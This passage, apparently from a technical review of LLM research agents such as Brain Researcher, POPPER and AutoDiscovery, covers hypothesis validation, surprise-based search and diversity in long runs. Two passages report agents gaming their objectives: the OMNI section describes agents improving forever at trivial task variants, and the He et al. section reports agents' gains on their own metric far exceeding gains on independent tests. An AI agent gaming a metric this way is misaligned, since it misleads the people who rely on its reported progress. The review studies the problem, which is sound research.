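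Both conditions included general-purpose tools, but only one included the registry, the knowledge graph and the rules. In a further test without direct access to the knowledge graph, the models chose an acceptable route 86.2% of the time. This test was scored differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from the catalogue of tools. The team also helped to write the answer key, which may share vocabulary with the registry. Every request came with its question already chosen, so the benchmark did not test whether an agent would choose relevant questions.

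The second benchmark consisted of 50 open-ended questions about neuroimaging. Each statement in the answers passed if at least two of three LLM judges found that its source fully supported it. The share that passed, averaged over the questions, rose from 4.6% to 22.0%. With Brain Researcher, the models produced 1,673 statements, which divide as follows.

| Result | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
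| No source given | 859 | 51% |
| Source fully supports the statement | 370 | 22% |
| Real source on a different point | 289 | 17% |
| Source supports only part of it | 124 | 7% |
| Judges disagreed or could not decide | 31 | 2% |

About half of the statements had no source, so the low figure does not mean that 78% of them were false. When there was a source, it fully supported the statement about 45% of the time, compared with roughly 15% without Brain Researcher. The judges' majority vote never classed a source as fabricated, so the main problem was that the system retrieved papers about something else.

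The three judges were also among the seven models tested. But human verdicts on 272 scored items matched the automated verdicts in 96% of cases, so bias among the judges is unlikely to explain the improvement.

### An error that passed the review

In a schizophrenia study, a collaborator had predicted that patients and healthy people would differ more in connections between functional domains of the brain than in connections within them. The study tested this with a multiverse analysis, which runs many defensible specifications of one question. A server fault caused Brain Researcher to fall back on a general coding agent, which counted every specification with a p-value below 0.05 as support, even when the direction of the difference contradicted the prediction. As a result, the prediction appeared to hold in almost every specification.

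The automated review missed the mistake, but a human reviewer found it by inspecting the code, the output files and a plot of the results. After correction, 12 of 24 distinct comparisons supported the prediction. The result depended entirely on how the researchers measured connectivity, with two measures supporting the prediction in every comparison and two in none, so the claim became "qualified". The developers then added a check that the test matches the predicted direction and a warning when the system falls back on a general agent.

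In a later test on 60 short cases, the review caught all 16 invalid analyses. With only 16 to catch, the true miss rate could still be as high as 19%, and the team had assembled the test cases after adding the new check. Chen and colleagues also warn that a "reviewed" label could make people less careful.

None of the five research projects used the full procedure with a sealed commitment card, although two froze follow-up analyses before running them. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the full procedure only on a public example, which a conventional program ran without an LLM. How well it would constrain an LLM agent in real research is still untested.

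### POPPER's relevance filter

Brain Researcher mainly checks whether a method is valid for its purpose. POPPER, described in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), also checks whether each test is relevant to the question. A person or another program supplies a hypothesis, for example, that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. One LLM agent proposes a test, a relevance checker scores it, and another agent runs the analysis.

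A proposed test is relevant only if it should find no effect when the main hypothesis is false. If the hypothesis is that standing up early shortens a hospital stay, an agent might test whether patients who stand early are younger than the others. They probably are, whether or not standing early shortens their stay, so a tiny p-value would wrongly count as support for the hypothesis.

The checker scores each proposal from 0.1 (irrelevant) to 1.0 (direct evidence or a clear mechanism). If the score is below a preset threshold, POPPER discards the proposal and requests another.

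POPPER also has to control false positives over a sequence of tests whose length nobody fixes in advance. It converts the p-value of each test into an e-value:

eᵢ = κ × pᵢ^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

A small p-value gives a large e-value. POPPER multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis once

E = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ ≥ 1/α.

Here α is the false-positive rate that the analyst will tolerate. At α = 0.1, the product has to reach 10. The reported totals for ZAP70 imply κ = 0.5 and an e-value of 0.5 for a test that failed to run:

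| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does ZAP70's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is ZAP70 active in the same tissues as genes in that pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that alter ZAP70's activity also alter the pathway's? | No result | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Do rare variants of ZAP70 go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

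If there is nothing to find, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average e-value is ∫₀¹ κp^(κ−1) dp = 1. The sequence then resembles a series of fair bets. Someone who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching £10. POPPER can therefore stop as soon as the product of the e-values reaches 10 without raising the error rate.

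This guarantee requires the agent to choose each test before seeing the data the test will use, so the agent that designs the tests sees only descriptions of the tables. The guarantee also requires every test to be relevant. Huang and colleagues evaluated a relevance checker on shuffled data, in which any positive result is false, with a target false-positive rate of 10%. On two sets of immune-gene hypotheses, the rate was about 8% with the checker and 30% to 34% without it. On a third set, covering six fields, it was 10.3% with the checker and 13.4% without. These results are dated, since they come mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but the guarantee still depends on filtering out irrelevant tests, whichever model proposes them.

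The filter also made mistakes. In a sample of 90 proposals, it rated about 84% as strongly relevant, while human raters gave that score to 77%. The analysis can also depart from an approved test. In one case, the plan was to test whether variants near a gene were linked to immune traits related to interleukin-2, but the agent that ran the analysis looked only at how variants affected the gene's own activity in one type of white blood cell. The result was highly significant but irrelevant, and POPPER accepted a false hypothesis.

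The false-positive limit applies to one hypothesis at a time, so an exploring agent that passes many hypotheses to POPPER still faces the multiple-testing problem. Huang and colleagues point out that an analyst can use the e-values to correct for it. POPPER also judges a test's relevance only to the hypothesis it receives, so it could run a series of relevant tests of whether a hospital had changed its measuring rod, even if that hypothesis had no bearing on the research question.

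### Leaving the question open

The main objection to tight limits is that they can rule out the unexpected findings that are the reason to explore. If the analyst allows only questions about anaesthetics, the agent will not find that patients who stand up early go home sooner. In *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of fixed neuroimaging workflows, which they say leave no way to compare alternative strategies or adapt to intermediate evidence.

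Researchers can also limit the agent's methods and claims while leaving the question open. Chen and colleagues tried this with TRIBE, a model that predicts brain activity from video, audio and language. They asked how its internal representation of natural sounds changes from early to late layers. The agent compared all 15 pairs of six sound categories without choosing one in advance. Tools and voices showed the largest change, but the pattern varied between sound collections. The agent therefore proposed following up the contrast between speech and tools, which ranked third. The researcher approved this, then froze both the prediction that later layers bring speech and tools closer together and the method for testing it.

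The prediction held in 11 of 12 comparisons on new sounds from the same four collections. It also held in three of four other collections, but the corrected p-value was 0.396 and the test was closed as inconclusive in review. The open search had produced a specific question that nobody had asked at the start, and the frozen test kept the team from treating a promising pattern as established.

This is only one project, and a person chose the follow-up, but it shows that strict tests are compatible with an open search. Limits on methods can still narrow the questions. An agent that relies on a registry will tend to pursue questions that suit the registered tools, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system may favour well-represented questions over unusual experiments and little-studied populations. An analyst who wants unexpected findings should therefore keep the list of tools broad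 and be strict about what counts as confirmed. That leaves the agent with far more permitted questions than it can test, so it also needs a way to decide which to try first.

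## Ranking hypotheses by how much they surprise the model

AutoDiscovery guides its search by Bayesian surprise, which measures how much a test result changes the model's belief in a hypothesis. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst released the method in July 2025, and Ai2 has run it as an online service since February 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), researchers had used the service to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses by the end of May.

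Agarwal and colleagues chose Bayesian surprise partly because Shi and Evans found in 2023 that improbable research often has high impact. They also wanted a score that did not depend on anyone's definition of "interesting".

### Turning answers into a belief

AutoDiscovery measures how strongly an LLM believes a hypothesis by prompting it many times to judge whether the hypothesis is true or false. The answers can differ because sampling is partly random. In the main 2025 experiments, it prompted GPT-4o 30 times before each test, with only the hypothesis, and 30 times afterwards, with the results added.

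If k_prior of the first n answers are "true", the belief before the test is

Beta(1 + k_prior, 1 + n − k_prior).

A Beta distribution is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, which here represent the probability that the data support the hypothesis. Its mean is the first number in the brackets divided by the sum of both. The two 1s stand for a starting point at which every probability is equally likely, and the curve narrows as answers accumulate. If k_post of the n answers after the test are "true", the system adds them to the earlier ones:

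Beta(1 + k_prior + k_post, 1 + (n − k_prior) + (n − k_post)).

Suppose the system asks the model ten times about the hypothesis that hip patients over 75 go home sooner after a spinal anaesthetic than after a general one. Before the test, eight answers are "true", so the belief is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. The program then finds no difference between the groups, and only one of the next ten answers is "true". The belief becomes Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45.

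The system keeps the old answers because new evidence tends to override the model's earlier beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, for which GPT-4o's mean belief was 0.96. After they gave the model 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its mean belief fell to 0.51, close to the 0.5 that would indicate no prior opinion. Combining the old answers with the new ones gave 0.74.

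### From belief to surprise

The size of the surprise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

BS = ∫₀¹ p_post(θ) × ln[p_post(θ) / p_prior(θ)] dθ.

Here p_prior and p_post are the two Beta curves, and θ is the probability that the data support the hypothesis. For the anaesthetic example, the result is about 2.43 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

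A second condition sets the score to zero unless the mean belief crosses 0.5 or moves to or from exactly 0.5. If all ten answers after the test had been "true", the belief would have become Beta(19, 3), with a mean of 0.86. The divergence would be 0.58 nats, but the score would be zero because the mean would only have moved further above 0.5.

If the system asks the model n times before the test and n times after, a belief that starts above 0.5 falls to 0.5 or below only if the two rounds together produce at most n "true" answers. If eight of ten answers are "true" before the test, at most two can be "true" afterward. A confident belief therefore falls that far only when almost all the later answers contradict it.

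The following table applies the score to four hypotheses about the hip data, with invented answer counts out of ten.

| Hypothesis | "True" before | "True" after | Mean belief | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who stand on the day of surgery go home sooner | 9 | 10 | 0.83 → 0.91 | 0 |
| East-ward nurses wait longer between blood-pressure readings | 5 | 10 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Over-75s go home sooner after a spinal anaesthetic | 8 | 1 | 0.75 → 0.45 | 2.43 |
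| Patients who had surgery after 1 March are taller | 1 | 10 | 0.17 → 0.55 | 4.12 |

The result about the new measuring rod ranks first, while the one ward staff could use, about early standing, scores zero. The anaesthetic result deserves its high score, because surgeons would want to know that a common belief is wrong for their patients.

The blood-pressure result scores as surprising because the model's belief started neutral and then shifted. The same thing happens in practice, as in Ai2's example of a strong surprise from breast cancer data. Among patients with mutations in the gene PIK3CA, TP53 mutations were rarer than expected, and the model's mean belief moved from 0.50 to 0.82. The oncologists involved found the result striking, but a belief can start at 0.50 simply because nobody has had a reason to write about the question.

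Ranking by surprise can also favour errors. Suppose that 1,000 hypotheses each have a 10% chance of being true, and that a test detects 80% of real effects and wrongly reports 5% of absent ones. Testing them all will produce about 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so 36% of the positive results will be wrong. If each hypothesis had an 80% chance of being true, only 1.5% would be wrong. Positive results that contradict a well-founded belief are therefore most likely to be flukes, and the score does not adjust for the number of tests the agent has already run. In the 2025 experiments, however, most of the surprising results moved the model from belief to disbelief. For those results, the main risk is that the dataset was too small to show a real effect.

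### Searching a tree of hypotheses

The system only knows how surprising a hypothesis is after testing it, so it needs a way to guess where the next surprise will be. It arranges the hypotheses in a tree, with the follow-ups to each hypothesis as its children, and searches the tree in four steps:

1. Starting at the root, it moves down the tree to choose a hypothesis to follow up.
2. The LLM reads the experiments and results on that branch and proposes a new hypothesis.
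3. The system tests the hypothesis and records whether the result was surprising.
4. It adds the outcome to the record of every hypothesis further up the branch.

This is Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play the board game Go. In the first step, the system compares the available hypotheses by the formula

UCT(H) = S(H) / N(H) + C × √(2 ln N(parent) / N(H)).

N(H) is the number of tests in the branch that starts at H, and S(H) is how many of them were surprising. The first term favours branches that have already produced surprises, and the second, weighted by the constant C, favours branches with few tests. In this original version, each surprising result counts as 1 whatever its size, so the search would favour the measuring rod and the anaesthetic equally.

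Suppose a hypothesis has two branches below it. One is about anaesthetics and has produced four surprises in ten tests. The other is about blood-pressure readings and has produced none in two. With C = 1 and 13 tests in all, including the parent's own, the anaesthetic branch scores 1.12 and the blood-pressure branch 1.60, so the system tests the blood-pressure branch next. After three more unsurprising tests there, the anaesthetic branch scores 1.14 and the blood-pressure branch 1.05, and the search goes back to anaesthetics.

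The system must also decide when to start a new branch. Under a rule called progressive widening, it adds a child to a hypothesis only while the number of children is below k × N(H)^α, where N(H) is the number of tests in the hypothesis's branch. For example, if k = 1 and α = 0.5, a hypothesis with 16 tests in its branch can have four children, and one with 100 tests can have ten. When a hypothesis reaches its limit, the search moves down to the child with the highest UCT score. This keeps the LLM from listing hundreds of separate first ideas and following up none of them.

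### The 2026 version

Agarwal and colleagues revised the method in February 2026. A model that assigns a hypothesis a fairly high probability may answer "true" nearly every time, which makes it look almost certain. The new version therefore offers five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The model can also decline to comment, which distinguishes a lack of information from evenly balanced evidence.

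The score is now the change in mean belief instead of the KL divergence, and the search gives larger rewards for larger changes. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that also lets earlier findings alter the belief before a test. It counts a change of at least 0.3 as surprising, a threshold the TP53 result only just meets.

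Progressive widening had produced broad, shallow trees, so the developers replaced it. The search now compares each hypothesis with its children and moves down the tree until it reaches one that scores higher than its children or has none. This produces longer chains of follow-ups and more complex hypotheses. Each run starts with eight separate ideas by default, and researchers can add their own.

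### Finding more surprises

In their 2025 experiments, Agarwal and colleagues ran the original version of AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a limit of 500 hypotheses per dataset. They compared it with four other ways of choosing what to test: independent attempts, a single chain of follow-ups, a greedy search that always pursued the best branch so far, and a beam search that kept the eight best candidates at each level. AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more results that surprised the model than these methods did, and came first on 17 of the 21 datasets.

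The advantage over the greedy search disappeared when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model. They suggest that o4-mini proposes fewer duplicates, so a search that stays on one branch wastes less of its budget. With a better model, the search method may matter less, at least for the first 500 hypotheses.

These comparisons measure success by the same quantity that the search optimizes. They show that the tree search is good at finding results that surprise the model, but showing that those results also surprise or help people requires separate evidence.

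### Whether people were surprised

Agarwal and colleagues tested this by having three people rate each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. The hypotheses came from four versions of the search. One scored hypotheses by Bayesian surprise, and the other three used the share of "yes" answers when the model was asked directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. The table gives the average human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

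| What guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked if surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked if interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked if useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Agarwal and colleagues describe the first figure as meaning that 67% of the findings surprised domain experts. The difference from the other scores is too large to be chance, and it supports measuring the model's beliefs before and after a test instead of asking for its opinion. Part of the advantage may arise because Bayesian surprise depends on the test result, as a person's surprise does, while the one direct question the paper quotes is only about the hypothesis.

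The 67% also does not match the paper's breakdown of the ratings. Agarwal and colleagues divided them by how familiar people were with the dataset and its field, and found 64% for low familiarity, 66% for medium and 62% for high. An ordinary average of these cannot exceed 66%, so either the researchers calculated the overall figure differently or one of the numbers is wrong. The paper does not explain which. The discrepancy is small compared with the gap between 67% and 21%.

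The term "domain experts" overstates the raters' expertise. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, and required a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or the natural sciences. An engineer could therefore be judging a hypothesis about household savings. The typical rater spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. The high-familiarity group is closer to experts, and its 62% suggests that the result does not depend on ignorance of the field, although raters assessed their own familiarity.

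### Interest and usefulness

The last two columns of the table, interest and usefulness, matter more for domain relevance. People gave nearly the same ratings for both whichever score had guided the search. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these qualities are too subjective to measure clearly, and that automatic measures of them are unlikely to guide a search well.

Subjectivity alone is a weak explanation, because individual differences in taste largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of hypotheses. If surprising findings were much more useful, the average should still have been higher. A simpler explanation is that ranking by surprise does not select for usefulness. Between the first two rows of the table, surprise falls from 0.67 to 0.11 while usefulness rises from 0.79 to 0.80. This is consistent with Silberschatz and Tuzhilin's 1995 claim that surprise and actionability are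 in general independent.

The survey may also have been too insensitive to detect a difference. It asked whether knowing the truth of a hypothesis "could" be useful to the rater or to the scientific community, and raters could say yes to almost any hypothesis out of politeness. It included no trivial or randomly chosen hypotheses for comparison, so we can't tell whether 0.79 is high. A better test would ask people who own a dataset which findings they would spend a week following up.

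Bodhisattwa Majumder, one of AutoDiscovery's developers, makes a more modest claim for it in The AI Economy's *Ai2’s AutoDiscovery Uses AI to Find Hidden Hypotheses in Big Data*. He says that a surprising result is "worth looking at", and that perhaps one or two of those that surprise scientists would merit a paper.

### Surprise and relevance in breast cancer data

Cancer researchers at Providence, a hospital group in the western United States, have tested AutoDiscovery on data they know well, with encouraging early results. Paulson, Stanton and Reitz report in *Revealing What Was Missed* that it reproduced established findings, such as the higher frequency of BRAF gene mutations in younger melanoma patients, and marked them as unsurprising. A surprise score can therefore partly filter for relevance by removing findings that everyone already knows.

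*Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer* (Majumder, Linak and colleagues, August 2026) describes an unguided run on records of 1,097 breast cancer patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public database. The system received only basic information about the structure of the data. It tested 100 hypotheses at about $0.19 each, and in 27 cases the result raised the model's belief in the hypothesis. The researchers judged none of them clinically useful.

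Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) also reports that some hypotheses from the collaboration looked statistically surprising but "made little biological or clinical sense without expert context". Majumder calls the missing ability scientific taste, the judgment that separates an interesting result from one that is trivial, implausible, already understood or unlikely to lead anywhere. Measuring the change in belief can help identify what is already understood, but it does not filter out implausible results, which score highly because the model had rated them unlikely.

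A breast cancer specialist then wrote notes of 1 to 47 words on 26 of the 27 hypotheses; the remaining one was a duplicate. This took about ten minutes per hypothesis, or roughly four hours in total. The team gave the notes to the system, which tested 500 more hypotheses. The tests raised the model's belief in 108 of these, many of which confirmed familiar biology, and raised it by more than 0.2 for 13.

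The researchers focused on those 13. They found the top two notable but not immediately actionable. The third hypothesis was that two genes, PDCD1 and CD274, are more active in invasive lobular carcinoma than in invasive ductal carcinoma, even after adjusting for the tumours' hormone-receptor and HER2 status. The genes produce the proteins PD-1 and PD-L1, which restrain immune cells and which some cancer drugs block. Lobular carcinoma accounts for about 15% of US breast cancers. Doctors had regarded these tumours as poor candidates for the drugs, and several trials had excluded patients who had them, so the result was relevant to existing decisions about who should receive the drugs.

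Majumder and colleagues then checked the finding in a European dataset, comparing 74 lobular with 696 ductal tumours of the most common subtype. Both genes were slightly more active in the lobular tumours (medians of 5.54 against 5.48 and 5.51 against 5.45), with p-values just above 0.03. In the laboratory, 12 lobular tumours contained more immune cells carrying PD-1 than six samples of normal breast tissue. This supports an immune response in lobular tumours, but it cannot confirm the difference between the two cancers because the laboratory comparison included no ductal tumours.

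Earlier studies had also suggested stronger immune responses in lobular tumours, so the finding was not wholly new. According to GeekWire, the team cautioned that it does not prove immunotherapy would work in these patients. Unlike any finding from the unguided run, though, it was relevant enough to justify further research. Ai2 (2026) announced in August that Providence was installing AutoDiscovery on its own systems to analyze protected patient data.

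The contrast between the runs suggests that the specialist's four hours of work helped, but the guided run was also five times as long. If one hypothesis in 500 were useful without any guidance, a run of 100 would find none about 82% of the time. Testing the effect of the notes would require two runs of equal length and a judge who didn't know which run each result came from. The unguided run is stronger evidence about whether surprise predicts usefulness, because the model's belief in all 27 hypotheses had increased and none was clinically useful.

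### Asking a model what people find interesting

An older approach, *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), uses the model's knowledge of human interests directly. It concerns agents that learn skills in simulated worlds and have to choose what to practise. Such agents often choose tasks by learning progress, which means favouring those on which they are currently improving. But an agent can improve forever at trivial variations, such as rearranging cutlery in slightly different ways. Zhang and colleagues argued that any hand-made formula for novelty or diversity has a similar loophole that lets an agent satisfy it without doing anything worthwhile.

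OMNI therefore uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. It multiplies the chance of practising a boring task by 0.001, so the agent almost never practises one. One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossibly hard ones. Agents learned three of the interesting tasks when tasks were chosen at random, nine when they were chosen by learning progress, and 14 when OMNI's filter was added to learning progress.

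The filter worked almost as well as one given the right answers. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and in the main test most of these repeated another task with a different number. It is easier to recognize that collecting six pieces of wood is much like collecting five than to know which of two gene comparisons matters to an oncologist. A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a second check, in which a model compares each newly written task with the most similar earlier ones and judges whether it is interestingly new.

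Agarwal and colleagues rejected this approach. They considered automatic substitutes for human judgment unreliable because scientists often disagree about what is interesting. More recent evidence from mathematics suggests that people agree more than this implies. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) studied which theorems mathematicians single out in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs. Mathematicians do this by naming theorems, listing them as main results or including them in curated lists.

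Gangloff tried to predict these choices from measurable features, such as the length of the proof relative to the statement and the number of subfields it draws on. In pairs of theorems where mathematicians had singled out only one, the features ranked that one higher 78% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of choice. A language model that read only the statement did so 76% to 81% of the time, and combining the two raised this to 81% to 87%. A single set of weights for the features kept 91% to 99% of their predictive power across the three types of choice, so mathematicians value many of the same things in all three.

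Theorems were less likely to be singled out if a general language model assigned their wording a low probability. This differs from Bayesian surprise, which measures a change in belief rather than the probability of a text, but it is another sign that what is unexpected under a model may not be what people value.

The result may not carry over to data analysis. Theorems have explicit proofs, and mathematicians have left a public record of their choices, but hospitals don't record which comparisons their surgeons found worthwhile. The features were also poor at choosing between close variants of a theorem. After Gangloff removed clues from the surrounding text, they picked the real result in 33% of cases, compared with 21% by chance. An exploring agent constantly faces this kind of choice, for example when it tests one comparison in women, in diabetics and in the over-75s. Even so, this study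 and Evans's 2026 survey, in which scientists rated LLM-generated research ideas, both suggest that a score can learn something about relevance from people's choices or ratings, which AutoDiscovery's score does not use.

### Whether a search for surprise is curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that most LLM agents only appear to be curious. An LLM's weights stay fixed while it works, so trying many ideas or searching a tree changes what the model reads and how the system samples its answers, but not the model itself. In their view, a curious agent must do four things:

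- predict how its environment will respond to its actions
- improve those predictions from what it observes
- choose actions for what it expects to learn from them
- keep the improvement after the original observations have left its context

An agent in an open-ended setting must also choose for itself what to investigate.

These requirements come from decades of research on learning machines, including work on a failure known as the noisy TV problem. A program rewarded for failing to predict what it sees can end up watching a screen of random static, because it never learns to predict the next image. Researchers responded by rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error. A large hospital table contains similar noise in its thousands of small differences between wards, months and machines, and learning about one of them often does nothing to help predict the next.

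Amayuelas and colleagues regard AutoDiscovery as one of the better examples because it chooses its next test by predicting which will be informative. It also comes closer than the other systems they discuss to choosing its own questions, although people still supply the datasets. Letting an agent choose its own data too would have both benefits and drawbacks for an analyst, since the agent could move even further from the field's questions.

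The more important criticism in practice is that AutoDiscovery keeps its results in the search tree and doesn't update the model with them. In the original version, the model that answers the true-or-false questions about hypothesis 400 is unchanged from the start, so a reworded version of hypothesis 12 can score as surprising again.

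## Keeping a long search from repeating itself

The longer an exploring agent runs, the more of its hypotheses repeat earlier ones. Suppose it has found that hip patients over 75 go home no sooner after a spinal anaesthetic than after a general one. It may later test whether the type of anaesthetic affects length of stay in the over-75s, which is the same hypothesis in other words. Or it may test this in the over-80s, where the first result largely implies the answer.

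Repetition wastes more of the reviewer's time than the agent's. If 100 of 500 tests repeat earlier ones, the agent spends about two hours on the repeats at AutoDiscovery's rate of 75 seconds per hypothesis. A reviewer working at the breast cancer specialist's pace of ten minutes per hypothesis spends almost 17 hours on them.

### Why long runs narrow

One cause is that search programs favour whatever has scored well so far. Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, describe a simple case in which a program starts with many hypotheses and repeatedly selects among them by score. After n rounds, the share of hypothesis x is proportional to

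exp(−n × β × h(x)),

where h(x) is a penalty (lower is better) and β is the strength of selection. If two hypotheses have penalties 0.1 apart and β is 1, the better one is 1.1 times as common after one round and about 148 times as common after 50. A difference that small may be noise, yet it all but eliminates the alternative. Wang and colleagues point out that scientists usually want several distinct hypotheses, because a later and more expensive test may refute the favourite.

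An agent's conversation history can also keep it on one idea. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) studied agents on 13 research and engineering tasks, with runs of up to 107 hours. On one task, eight runs of the same agent levelled off at best scores between 68 and 100, and most of each run's later attempts resembled its earlier ones. The researchers then interrupted runs a third and two thirds of the way through the budget. Each time, they started four copies of the agent with the same files but an empty chat history, and later continued with the best copy. These runs averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for uninterrupted runs with the same budget.

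On 11 of the tasks, clearing the history alone raised the score from 0.45 to 0.55, running four copies with their history intact raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. An analyst could easily clear the history by restarting an agent with its file of findings but without its conversation. Picking the best copy is harder in open-ended exploration, which has no agreed score.

A search can easily narrow unnoticed because the wording keeps changing. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents spend 500 rounds editing code that trains or prompts small language models. The edits differed from each other as much at the end as at the start, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%. By round 300, the gains on the agents' own metric were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as those on independent tests.

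He et al. reduced the loss of variety by 69.1% with three additions. The first weights each kind of change by p^(−1/τ), where p is its share of recent edits and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, a kind that makes up half of recent edits gets a weight of 2, and one that makes up 5% gets 20. The second rejects near-copies of the last 200 accepted changes, and the third undoes recent work when the independent results fall too far behind.

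Scoring ideas one at a time does not reveal the problem either. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each look new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates. A short trial may also miss the problem, because in the case study *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), plateaus and anchoring on early choices emerged only over hundreds of experiments.

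### How close agents stay to known methods

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, measured how far agents' machine-learning methods differ from published human methods. They collected 327 human methods across six tasks, such as image classification and time-series forecasting. For each task, LLMs divided the human methods into modules and listed the choices people had made for each module, and human experts corrected the result. Any method can then be described as a list of choices, and the distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. For example, two image classifiers that differ only in how they combine their predictions are at distance 1.

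Six agents attempted every task with and without a set of reference papers, for a total of 72 runs. Each run lasted up to 24 hours and could produce ten successive solutions. Of the agents' methods, 73.7% differed from the nearest human method in at most one module, including 45.3% that matched a human method in every module. Only 3.2% did not fit the modules at all.

The agents also repeated themselves. The solutions from one run covered a median of only 3.5 distinct designs, and the five most common designs for a task accounted for 59.7% of the methods on average. Agents searched for existing methods in only 2 of the 60 runs with internet access. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents rely mainly on what they learned in training. MLEvolve was an exception, as 57.2% of its methods differed from every human method by at least three modules.

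The comparison ignores settings and small differences in code, which makes exact matches more likely. Returning to a design that works is also reasonable when the aim is a high score. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about agents that choose their own questions, though it shows that ten attempts can produce far fewer than ten distinct ideas.

### Surprise measured against updated beliefs

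The original AutoDiscovery asks for the model's initial belief in each hypothesis as if the run had found nothing yet, so a hypothesis can look surprising even when earlier findings bear on it. In their June 2026 follow-up, Agarwal and colleagues examined how often this happens. They showed neuroscience and social science experts hypotheses from AutoDiscovery, each with the five most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. The experts judged earlier findings informative about 13 of 44 "surprising" hypotheses in neuroscience (29.54%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%).

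The paper's introduction describes these hypotheses as "substantially implied" by earlier discoveries, which is a stronger claim than saying the earlier findings were informative. The samples are also small, and the number of experts who took part is unclear because the appendix that should describe the study is still a placeholder.

Agarwal and colleagues' solution is to let the model read earlier findings before it states its initial belief. A result then counts as surprising only if

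|E[θ | test result] − E[θ | earlier findings]| ≥ 0.3.

Here E[θ] is the model's mean belief, and what the model has read comes after the bar. Suppose the agent proposes that spinal anaesthetics shorten hospital stays for patients over 80, after finding no such effect in patients over 75. The beliefs below are invented for this example.

| When the model states its belief | Mean belief |
|---|---|
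| Before reading any findings | 0.75 |
| After reading earlier findings | 0.50 |
| After the hypothesis's own test | 0.35 |

The original method compares the first belief with the last and finds a surprising change of 0.40. The new method compares the second belief with the last, and the change of 0.15 is below the threshold.

The system gives the model only the 25 earlier findings whose hypotheses are most similar to the current one. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each hypothesis's meaning. In runs of 800 tests, a model given all the earlier findings used 8.45 times as much text and predicted the results slightly less well. Retrieving five findings worked about as well as retrieving 25, but retrieving one worked less well.

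In runs of 200 tests on five datasets, the original method counted an average of 85.1 surprises, and updating the beliefs reduced that count by a net 31.8, or 37%. The updates eliminated 53.5% of the original surprises but also produced new ones, equal to 16% of the original number, where earlier findings had led the model to predict the wrong result. Some of these new surprises could be especially useful to an analyst because they are exceptions to a pattern the run seemed to have established.

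### Changing the reward and changing the candidates

Agarwal and colleagues also rewarded the search for finding results that were surprising under updated beliefs. The search then tested different hypotheses but found nearly the same number of surprises by this measure as before.

A likely reason is that the reward arrives too late. It influences which branch of the tree the search explores next, but AutoDiscovery then picks at random from a list of untested hypotheses at that point in the tree. If the list contains a restatement, the system may test it, and the low score comes only after the test has been run. The researchers therefore changed how the system picks from the list.

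They first added a filter that drops a hypothesis if earlier findings alone move the model's belief by more than 0.2:

|E[θ | earlier findings] − E[θ]| > 0.2.

In the example, the belief moves from 0.75 to 0.50, a change of 0.25, so the filter drops the hypothesis about the over-80s before any code runs.

The filter can discard useful hypotheses because it acts before anyone tests them. Suppose the agent proposes that spinal anaesthetics shorten stays in diabetics, and the model's belief again falls from 0.75 to 0.50 when it reads about the over-75s. If a test would have raised the belief to 0.90, the filter has discarded a real exception, with a surprise of 0.40 under updated beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting when evidence conflicts.

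From the remaining candidates, the system picks the one least like earlier hypotheses. Its similarity score for a candidate H is

s(H) = (1/k) × Σ sim(H, H′),

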